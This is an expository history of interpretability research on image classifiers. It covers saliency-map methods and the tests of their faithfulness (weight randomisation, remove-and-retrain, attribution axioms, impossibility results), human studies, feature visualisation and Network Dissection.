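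Images may also have drawn more attention because readers can check explanations of them by eye. A dog's outline is visible in a photograph, so a reader can see whether a heatmap matches it. A sentence's grammatical structure isn't visible in the text, and language researchers who cared about it had to look inside the network. Images are also faster to review, since a viewer can take in a page of fifty heatmaps within a minute, while reading fifty highlighted film reviews would take most of an afternoon. The table compares the types of data on the properties that made images convenient.

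| Type of data | Values can change slightly | Neighbouring values form shapes | Most people understand the raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time series | Yes | Yes, along one line | No |
| Text | No, because tokens are discrete | Words form phrases | Yes, by reading |
| Tables | Some columns | No | Only if the column names are clear |

Only images have all three properties in full, so the comparison can't show how much each property mattered. It also leaves out any effect of the vision community's size and habits.

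### Vision as the default subject

*Against Monodomainism* (Saphra, 2021) is a blog post from the end of Saphra's doctorate on how language models learn. She recalls introducing herself as working on "machine learning and natural language processing", while colleagues who studied image classifiers said only that they worked on machine learning.

Linguists call the default form of a word unmarked, such as "lion" as opposed to "lioness". Saphra argued that vision had become the unmarked domain of machine learning, the one researchers studied when they meant to learn about neural networks in general. To support this, she used Google Scholar to search papers from ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference, for the names or initials of CVPR, the vision conference, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). She ran the same searches for COLT, a conference on learning theory, and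 also counted mentions of some common small datasets.

| Papers searched | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020, by conference cited | 541 (CVPR) | 169 (ACL and related conferences) |
| COLT since 2017, by conference cited | 23 (CVPR) | 13 (ACL and related conferences) |
| ICML 2020, by dataset mentioned | 264 (MNIST) | 16 (WikiText or PTB) |

The ratio in the first row is 3.2 to 1, even though that row compares one vision conference with a family of language conferences. The ratio in the last row is more than 16 to 1. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was a standard first test for new methods, including many that were not specific to vision. This supports Saphra's argument that researchers treated images as the neutral choice.

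The searches are rough because they count papers that contain certain words. A paper that cites both conferences is counted twice, and "ACL" is also an abbreviation in computer security and medicine. WikiText and PTB are language-modelling corpora, so searches for them would miss papers on other language tasks. The figures come from a single year of ICML, eight years after AlexNet, so they could as easily be a result of vision's success as a separate cause of it. They also cover papers on every subject, few of which were probably about interpretability.

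Saphra and Wiegreffe later wrote that the standing of image classification "shaped the landscape of interpretability research", where gradient-based saliency was the dominant method in vision. Plausibly, researchers with a new explanation method wanted reviewers to recognise the network and the data, which at a general machine-learning conference meant using photographs. But the citation counts establish only that vision was prominent, and its effect on researchers' choices remains an inference.

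Saphra also disputed that images were neutral. Image classifiers learn labels that people chose from the words in their language. English has a name for every breed of dog but no common names for different packs of wolves, so a dataset of animals will have separate labels for the breeds but not for the packs.

### The American defence programme

Funding could have steered researchers more directly. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, issued a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), on 10 August 2016. The next day David Gunning presented the programme to potential bidders. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), divided its test problems into data analysis and autonomy. Research ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the aim was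 AI whose decisions end users could understand and appropriately trust.

DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes the two areas. In data analysis, a model had to classify events of interest in "heterogeneous, multimedia data". In autonomy, a system had to learn to act in simulated missions. DARPA chose these areas because they matched two approaches to machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and two military needs, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

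DARPA's examples were visual. In one set of slides, it imagined an analyst searching a huge collection of multimedia data with a system that picked out "two trucks performing a loading activity" and explained its choice. In a November 2017 update, Gunning used a cat to show what a good explanation would look like. The system would point out the fur, whiskers and claws, and show a picture of a distinguishing feature.

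Bidders had more freedom than these examples suggest. DARPA's published answers include one to a question about whether the data had to include images or video. In another answer, DARPA wrote that it preferred problems like those in the call but that this was "not a hard requirement". It gave higher priority to creative and compelling test problems that would drive research forward.

DARPA funded work on explaining decisions about visual material because intelligence analysts had more footage than they could watch, not because heatmaps were easy to check. The programme came too late to start the concentration on images, since the deconvnet, gradient maps, LRP and LIME all came before its funding call. Half of the programme also dealt with autonomy problems instead. It may well have kept some groups working on images who would otherwise have moved on, but showing that would require comparing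 what the funded groups studied before and after, and the programme's documents do not provide that comparison.

### Datasets with the objects already marked

Vision researchers also had data that suited heatmaps unusually well. To train and test programs that locate objects, people had drawn boxes around the objects in thousands of photographs or traced their outlines. Researchers could check a new heatmap method against these marks for free. Simonyan and colleagues did so in the ImageNet localisation contest, and Zhang and colleagues in the pointing game. By 2020, Schlegel and colleagues described general evaluation as often consisting only of something like the pointing game.

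This influence is well documented in that the papers name the datasets and report the scores. It is less certain whether the marks also drew people to images in the first place. *Are Universal Self-Supervised Learning Algorithms Within Reach?*, a Stanford HAI article about models that learn without labels, suggests a general motive. It reports that AI researchers have tended to favour fields where others have already done most of the labelling, because borrowing a familiar dataset is much easier than getting to know a new one.

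However, the article names speech recognition and text analysis alongside vision, so the existence of labels alone can't explain why text drew less attention than images. The kind of label may matter more. Boxes and outlines record where something is, which is also what a heatmap is meant to show. Language datasets often record grammatical categories, such as which words are nouns, and probes need those labels. Time series labels often apply to the whole recording, so they can't be used to check the results of either method. Each community may have explained its models in the terms its datasets already used. That fits the history, but it is an inference from the methods, not something researchers have reported about their own choices.

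### Striking figures

Vision papers had long relied on pictures to persuade. In *Attention is All They Need*, Goree, Appleby and colleagues (2022) studied these papers as designed objects, an approach they call media archaeology. They interviewed 12 veteran researchers in vision, graphics and visualization, and counted features of CVPR papers from 2013 to 2021.

Some computer vision papers open with a teaser image, which Goree and colleagues defined as a full-width figure on the first page. The share of papers with one rose from 2% in 2013 to 12% in 2021. Interviewees traced the custom to a 1996 computer graphics paper by Randy Pausch on a virtual reality ride. "It's a trailer. It's to get people in," one of them said. Goree and colleagues connect its spread to competition for attention, as the field grew too large for anyone to read everything.

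CVPR was distributing its papers digitally as early as 2005, so by 2016 researchers no longer had to pay for colour printing or redesign their figures in black and white. This made it easier to publish heatmaps, which lose much of their effect in grey.

In one example, Goree and colleagues set a figure from CVPR 2013 beside a still from a paper towel advertisement, where one brand wipes up a spill and the other does not. In the figure, five methods mark the most noticeable part of a photograph of a figurine, with the new method last and visibly best. These maps predict what stands out in a picture and do not explain a network, although both kinds are called "saliency maps". Papers on explanation methods use much the same layout, with a row of heatmaps for one photograph and the new method's at the end.

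The resemblance is suggestive, but the study does not concern interpretability, and none of its counts separate heatmaps from other figures. Goree and colleagues add that their reading of the papers was not systematic and that their interviewees, all senior, do not represent the field. Most papers also still had no teaser image. Nearly every CVPR paper had figures throughout the period, but the average stayed at six or seven, so vision papers did not gain figures during the decade of heatmaps.

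Vision researchers' older habit of judging results by eye may have mattered more. In the 1980s and 1990s, those who tested their programs at all usually printed some sample results. One interviewee recalled that in 1999 he could let reviewers "just eyeball the images". Researchers trained this way would have found it natural to present an explanation method with a page of examples.

For classifiers, though, that tradition was ending. Goree and colleagues call the AlexNet paper a turning point because its main evidence was a table of error rates with the best results in bold. The average number of tables in a CVPR paper then rose from two in 2013 to four in 2021, and a new method had to beat the old ones on a shared test. Nauta and colleagues' review includes many papers with only anecdotal evidence, which suggests that explanation methods faced the same demand later.

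## 2017 to 2024: tests of whether convincing heatmaps are true or useful

A heatmap centred on a dog cannot by itself show whether the classifier relies on the dog or the heatmap method highlights any prominent object. How useful the heatmap is as evidence depends on the method that produced it.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 classifiers rely on the object they are meant to recognise, and 20 rely on something else. One heatmap method is right 90% of the time in each group, so it highlights the object for 72 of the 80 and, by mistake, for 2 of the 20. Of the 74 classifiers whose heatmaps highlight the object, 72 rely on it, so such a heatmap raises the probability that a classifier relies on the object from 80% to about 97%. A second method highlights the object for every classifier, so its heatmaps leave the probability at 80%.

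A viewer who doesn't know which method she has can also learn about the method from its heatmaps. The truthful method highlights the object for 74 classifiers in 100 and the useless one for all 100, so each highlighted object is slight evidence that she has the useless one. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, highlighted objects from ten different classifiers should leave her about 95% sure that she has the useless method. This result depends on one classifier in five being unsound. If nearly all classifiers were sound, a truthful method would also produce a long run of highlighted objects, so the run would be weak evidence either way.

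A heatmap is more informative when it leaves the object dark. With the truthful method, this happens for 26 classifiers in 100, and only 8 of those 26 are sound, so the probability that the classifier is sound drops from 80% to 31%. The classifier that relied on a copyright tag in horse photographs was a case of this kind.

From 2017 onwards, several groups tested heatmap methods in ways that did not depend on whether the pictures looked right.

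### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the classifier by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and making the heatmaps again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues started with the layer nearest the output and worked down towards the pixels. For an Inception network trained on ImageNet, they did this in 17 stages, until nothing remained of the training, and compared the heatmaps from each stage with the originals. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

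When the researchers randomised the network's weights, gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same, however many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM had been the best method for helping crowd workers tell which of two objects an explanation depicted.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images before training. The network memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation's maps for this network looked somewhat different from those for a network trained on the true labels, yet they still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. They warned of confirmation bias, because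 a person who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap will readily take it as the reason for the label "bird".

Some methods had intermediate results. Several of these multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, or do something similar. The table uses four made-up pixels from an image of a white digit on a black background to show why this can mislead a viewer.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient in trained network | Product | Gradient after randomising | Product |
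|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Digit | 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Digit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Background | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The gradients are completely different, but both sets of products are zero on the background and large on the digit, so a heatmap that shows only the size of the products will show the digit both times. The signs of the products do change, and Adebayo and colleagues found the same on real images. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers, but when they ignored the signs, it stayed well above zero. A bird was still recognisable in the unsigned map after several stages of randomisation.

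### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel showed mathematically why guided backpropagation's heatmaps depend so little on the network. Their proof starts with a network whose weights are all random.

In a simple example, a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0), and four filters have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The weighted sums are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so ReLU keeps the first two and sets the others to zero. Each filter occurs twice in the network, once with a connection of +1 to the label's score and once with a connection of −1. This represents many random connections, half of them positive. Each method works back to the pixels by adding up a different set of filters.

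| Method | Which filters it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Active filters, with both signs | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | All filters with a positive connection | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | Active filters with a positive connection | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns the original patch at twice the brightness. A filter is active only if it resembles the patch to some extent. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with positive signs only, so their differences cancel and the resemblance remains. The gradient also uses the active filters, but half of them have a minus sign, so the resemblance cancels too. In a network with random weights, the cancellation is never exact, and the gradient map looks like noise.

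Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation on such a network approximately recovers the input image for every label. For filters of three by three pixels and three colours, about a thousand should keep the error below 0.1. The deconvnet does the same once the network includes max pooling, because the largest value in a neighbourhood nearly always comes from an active filter. This explains why Springenberg and colleagues had trouble with the deconvnet on a network without pooling.

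The proof does not directly apply to trained networks, because their weights are not random, so the evidence for those is experimental. Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 and a photograph of a tabby cat to make maps for the winning label and for other labels chosen at random. The gradient map changed greatly from label to label, while guided backpropagation and the deconvnet gave almost the same picture each time. In both of these methods, the step that made the pictures sharp enough to recommend also removed most of the information about the label.

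### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that Adebayo and colleagues may have blamed the methods for a property of the images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a network with random weights may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. The two networks' heatmaps would then be similar because both correctly showed what the network responded to. ImageNet has a milder version of the problem, since its photographs often show a single object in the middle.

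They therefore designed tasks in which the right maps had to differ. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST picture, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they placed together two small photographs of objects from different groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso. In the examples they printed, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered for the task, and its maps for untrained networks looked clearly different.

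This evidence consists mostly of example maps, which readers have to judge by eye. But Yona and Greenfeld built the tasks themselves, so they knew which object the network needed, which nobody knows for an ordinary photograph. Their result shows that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the network's training. It gives no reason to trust the method on a photograph of a single dog, where it may outline the dog regardless of training. Yona and Greenfeld accepted the principle behind the test but concluded that the test was too weak to distinguish between the many available methods.

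*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation test and reported that, for images, every method that did not alter gradients during backpropagation was sensitive to the weights. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who helped develop the integrated gradients method, had already objected to scores that ignored positive and negative signs, and their method passed when the signs were included.

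Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reported in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test disagreed with another measure of faithfulness. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions of each photograph with the highest attributions and recorded how far the network's score fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods, although they had done worse under randomisation. Several of these researchers had developed LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their explanations for the disagreement can be checked independently.

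Binder and colleagues argued that gradient maps got good results partly because they are noisy. The structural similarity index, a common way to compare two heatmaps, depends on how far the two maps vary together. Random noise does not vary together with anything, so a method that produced random dots would get an almost perfect score on a test of whether heatmaps change when the weights change.

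They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Their theorem compares two groups of activations of the same size, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the stronger group's contribution under random weights is positive, the weaker group contributes more only about 3% of the time. A ResNet is a type of network in which extra connections carry signals past each block of layers unchanged. Randomising one layer of a ResNet often had little effect on the scores for the labels, so the heatmap should not have changed much either.

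Binder and colleagues recommended treating the test as pass or fail, without ranking the methods that pass. A method whose maps never change with the weights can't help find faults in a network, and none of the replies disputes this. Passing is weaker evidence than researchers sometimes assume, because maps of random noise would also change when the weights are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, presents an image classifier with built-in heatmaps, randomises its layers, finds that the maps change, and suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

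### Removing pixels and training again

Binder and colleagues acknowledged that their preferred measure also has a weakness. A photograph with many regions blurred or greyed out is unlike anything in the training set, so the classifier may fail because the photograph is strange rather than because the missing regions mattered.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect could be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information therefore remained in the images, and most of the fall in accuracy had come from their unfamiliar appearance.

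They turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". A heatmap method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. The researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If the ranking is good, the replaced pixels are the ones the new network needs, so accuracy should fall quickly. They repeated each training run five times, and covered 18 versions of the methods and three datasets: ImageNet, pictures of birds and pictures of food.

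Researchers removed the pixels each method ranked as most important, then retrained the model. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than choosing pixels at random, on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. Without retraining, the three methods had seemed to work. A toy problem showed how this could happen. Only 4 of its 16 features mattered, but a ranking that put those 4 last appeared good until the researchers retrained the model.

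SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to a photograph several times and averages the resulting maps, did not help either, although Hooker and colleagues noted that people often prefer such maps because they look less noisy. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3, −3, 2 and −2 in four noisy copies, and another has a gradient of 1 in all four. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1. The squared version gives them 6.5 and 1, so it keeps the pixel whose influence is strong but changes direction. Hooker and colleagues observed that both successful methods tended to remove whole objects, but left the reason for their success to future research.

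Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network is not the one that the heatmaps explain. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow. When researchers remove the snow and retrain, the new network may learn to recognise wolves by their ears. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues discussed such redundancy and tested at several levels of removal partly for this reason, but this helps only if they eventually remove all the alternative cues. ROAR measures whether a heatmap finds the information in the images that any network would need, which is close to faithfulness only when there are few ways to solve the task.

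Many later papers adopted the test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues had not included, was among the best methods. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which appeared at an ICML workshop in 2026, reports that the benchmark has a persistent bias related to how blurry the attributions are. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so its good result may be partly due to that bias.

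### Axioms in place of visual judgement

Other researchers stated in advance the requirements, or axioms, that a good attribution had to satisfy, hoping to avoid relying on either visual judgment or experiments. Enough axioms might rule out all but one method. Sundararajan, Taly and Qiqi Yan took this approach in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients.

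The method compares the image x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies by the total change in each pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the classifier's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The earlier three-pixel example had the score 2a + bc, with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5. Between a black baseline and the image, the gradient for b is c, which grows from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25. Multiplying this average by the change in b, which is 2, gives 0.5 for b. The table shows the other results and those for a grey baseline, in which every pixel starts at 0.5.

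| Pixel | Value | Attribution from black | Attribution from grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 1.75 |

With a black baseline, the attributions add up to the score of 3, and b and c share their joint contribution equally, whereas occlusion had counted it twice. With a grey baseline, they add up to 1.75, the score of 3 minus the grey image's score of 1.25. The completeness axiom requires attributions to add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

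Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input, even if their layers differ. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because it uses only the gradients of the overall function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that LRP does not, so its attributions may partly reflect how the network was built.

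The axioms do not determine which baseline to use. In the table, pixel c is as important as b when measured from black but has no importance when measured from grey. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of this choice in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They took a network that classified MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and built a copy that accepted values from −1 to 0, adjusting the constants in its first layer to compensate. The two networks had the same weights and made the same predictions.

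For example, a single unit that computes 2x + 1 outputs 1.8 for an input of 0.4. Its copy receives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and computes 2x + 3, so it also outputs 1.8. The gradient is 2 for both, but the gradient multiplied by the input is 0.8 for the original and −1.2 for the copy, so a pixel that supported the label in the original appears to oppose it in the copy.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks. LRP gave different ones, and so did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The change has some justification, because zero stands for black in the original network and white in the copy, so the two maps compare the input with different reference images. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was a black image for both networks. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a chequered pattern instead of a constant, again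 with a compensating change in the network, and the pattern appeared in the heatmaps for both baselines. This is a more serious failure, since the pattern had no effect on any prediction.

Guided backpropagation passed this test but failed the randomisation test. Integrated gradients satisfied its axioms but did worse than random guessing under ROAR. Each test checks for one kind of fault, so a method can pass and still have others.

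### What a complete attribution leaves out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the axioms can prevent attributions from revealing how a model behaves. The proof covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

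A hypothetical lender's model scores applicants by income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero. An applicant earning £50,000 wants to know whether earning more would raise her score.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £40,000 | 40 | 60 |
| £50,000 | 50 | 50 |
| £60,000 | 60 | 40 |

Completeness requires an attribution of 50 − 0 = 50 for income in both models, but a rise of £10,000 would help her under model A and harm her under model B. The attribution compares her score with the baseline, while she wanted to know how changes near her current income would affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that pairs of models with the same attribution but different behaviour exist for almost any question about how a model behaves near a given input, if the model can bend in enough places, as ordinary neural networks can.

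They stated the result in terms of tests. Suppose that someone uses attributions to decide whether a model is of type B. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability with which she detects a model of type B, over all such models, and specificity the lowest probability with which she clears a model of type A. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gives 50% for both, so no test based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. The same holds for deciding whether a model is sensitive to a feature at all, which someone looking for a spurious cue wants to know. A plain gradient can answer that question correctly for a small enough change.

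This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They tested how well attributions predicted the effect of raising or lowering a feature and the output's sensitivity to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in nearly every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

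The image result is too harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature. The copyright tag on the horse photographs covered many pixels, and a method could rank each of them badly and still highlight the correct corner. But the proof also extends to groups of features, so using larger regions does not remove the difficulty in principle.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For one feature and a model whose output changes at a limited rate, their formula implies that five well-spread trials would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a 1% effect from a 5% change in that feature. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and they estimated roughly 20,000 for ten pixels under a watermark. Researchers need far fewer trials if they already suspect something specific, as they did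 when they pasted the copyright tag onto the Ferrari.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, reports a related limit, which is that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two columns of a table are nearly identical, one trained model may rely on the first and another, equally accurate, may rely on the second. A faithful ranking would differ between the two models, so it would not be stable. Leaving the two columns unranked would avoid the conflict but make the ranking incomplete. A computer has checked the proofs, which guards against errors of logic but not against assumptions that fit badly. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so the same difficulty should affect images.

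### Whether heatmaps help people

Whether a heatmap passes these tests doesn't determine whether it helps people. Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied people working with an image classifier to classify ordinary photographs and photographs altered to fool the network. The photographs came from ImageNet and Stanford Dogs, a collection labeled by breed.

Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images, which requires no explanation method. On the dog breeds, people working with the classifier and heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. Nguyen also found that the automatic scores researchers used to compare heatmap methods correlated poorly with how well people performed.

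A person working with a classifier can easily do worse than the classifier alone. Suppose the classifier is right 85% of the time, and the person overrules it in 10% of the cases where it is right and corrects it in 20% of the cases where it is wrong. Together they are right in 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 79.5% of cases. To be worth showing, a heatmap has to make people better at telling the classifier's errors from its successes. It is hard to see how a heatmap could do this for dog breeds. Two breeds differ in the shape of the muzzle or the set of the ears, and a bright patch over the face would fit either label, so a person who can't tell the breeds apart learns only that the classifier used the part of the image showing the dog.

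Heatmaps had done better in LIME's husky experiment, where most of the students noticed the snow, and in Grad-CAM's study of trust, where people could tell which of two networks was more accurate. The snow was easy to spot, and the students had to judge the classifier as a whole, whereas Nguyen's participants had to judge one photograph at a time. The results are compatible if heatmaps are useful for noticing that a model relies on something it should not, and much less useful for deciding whether a particular answer is right.

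### Whether plausibility should count

The tests showed that a plausible heatmap need not be faithful, but explanations still have to make sense to people. A list of one number per pixel could be perfectly faithful and still explain nothing to anyone, which is why LIME's developers used superpixels instead. If an engineer has established by experiment that a classifier relies on a copyright tag, the best way to tell her colleagues is to show them a clear picture of the tag.

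In that case the experiment supplies the evidence and the picture communicates it. Problems arise when the picture also has to serve as the evidence. Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps by discarding information about the label, so a researcher who picks the most convincing of several methods may be choosing a less faithful one. Nguyen's results also weaken the defence, because maps that people could read easily did not help them with the task.

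People could still catch some failures by eye. A chequered pattern in the heatmap of a handwritten digit, for example, is visibly wrong. Kindermans and colleagues noted that such failures would be harder to spot with sound or language, where people cannot inspect the highlighted parts so easily. A wrong baseline might distort the attributions for a recording just as badly without anybody noticing. Images therefore made it easier for researchers to reject bad explanations, although the usual practice had been to accept ones that looked good.

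## 2017 to 2023: from heatmaps to the features inside image networks

Some researchers who distrusted heatmaps kept studying image classifiers but examined the hidden units instead. A heatmap can show that a dog's head affected the classification, but not whether the network responded to fur or to a pair of eyes, or how later layers used either feature to produce the label "dog".

Image networks were the obvious place to look for answers. Since 2009, researchers had been using activation maximisation on them, searching for an image that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Vision datasets contained outlines of thousands of objects, which a program could compare with a unit's activity, and neuroscientists had decades of experience in testing visual cells with drawn shapes. Almost everyone agreed that first-layer units detected edges, which gave researchers an accepted result to build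 on. Image classifiers were also still the default subject of machine learning, which probably made them the natural place to try an alternative to saliency maps.

### Making the pictures readable

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explained how to get recognisable pictures out of activation maximisation in a deep network. Olah and Mordvintsev had earlier co-written the blog post behind DeepDream. They usually tried to excite a filter at every position in the image at once. If Aᵏᵤᵥ(x) is the activation of filter k at row u and column v for an image x, the search looks for

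x* = arg max Σᵤᵥ Aᵏᵤᵥ(x).

Without further constraints, this produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the filter responds to strongly, although no photograph contains anything like them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier fail.

They did not fully understand what caused the patterns, but they partly blamed layers that move their filters more than one pixel at a time. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large for pixels 3 and 5 as for their neighbours. Every step of the search then changes alternate pixels more, which produces a chequerboard in two dimensions.

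Researchers had tried three main remedies, known as regularisers. One penalises fine detail, for example by blurring the image after every step, but this also weakens genuine edges. Another shifts, turns or rescales the image at random before each step, so that the search becomes

x* = arg max E[ Σᵤᵥ Aᵏᵤᵥ(t(x)) ],

where t is the random change and E is the average over such changes. A chequerboard that depends on exact alignment stops working when the image moves by a pixel, whereas a drawing of an eye still works. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels and turned it by up to 5 degrees. The remaining approach uses a second model that has learned what photographs look like. It gives the most realistic pictures, but then nobody can be sure which details came from the network under study and which came from the second model.

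They also had the search program adjust the image as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels, with the waves scaled so that fine patterns no longer grew fastest. This improved the pictures considerably, but they could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also steered it towards more natural images.

A single picture could still mislead. One filter's picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures for the same filter, optimising them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the filter broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

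Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued for generating images by optimisation, even when the dataset already contains photographs that strongly activate a filter, because optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. A filter that detects dumbbells and one that detects the arms holding them could respond most strongly to the same photographs, but optimisation would add to the image only what raised the activation. The argument is good in principle, but the regularisers weaken it by adding the researchers' own idea of what a picture should look like.

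### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues wanted to replace the viewer's judgement of each picture with a measurement. They combined several datasets in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and they added colour labels. A program then compared each unit of a network with about 1,200 of these concepts.

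For each unit k, the program runs all the images through the network and finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the unit's sheet of activations to the size of the image and keeps the region above that level, Mₖ. If L꜀ is the region that people marked as concept c, the score is the overlap divided by the combined area, summed over the images x:

IoU = Σₓ |Mₖ ∩ L꜀| / Σₓ |Mₖ ∪ L꜀|.

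IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, dogs cover 4,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, and the score is 400/4,600, or about 0.09. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score was above 0.04, and labeled it with its highest-scoring concept.

That threshold is lenient. With only 200 shared pixels, the score would be 200/4,800, or 0.042, and the unit would count as a dog detector even though 80% of its region lay elsewhere. But a much stricter threshold would be unfair, because the program keeps only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activity, so even a perfect detector would cover only part of a common object. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

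Crowd workers checked the labels given to units in a version of AlexNet that recognised places. For each unit, they saw 15 images, with the regions where the unit responded most strongly highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the highlighted regions. The percentages below cover only units for which workers had agreed with an earlier human description.

| Layer | Units with an agreed description | Human descriptions accepted by a second group | Program's labels accepted |
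|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

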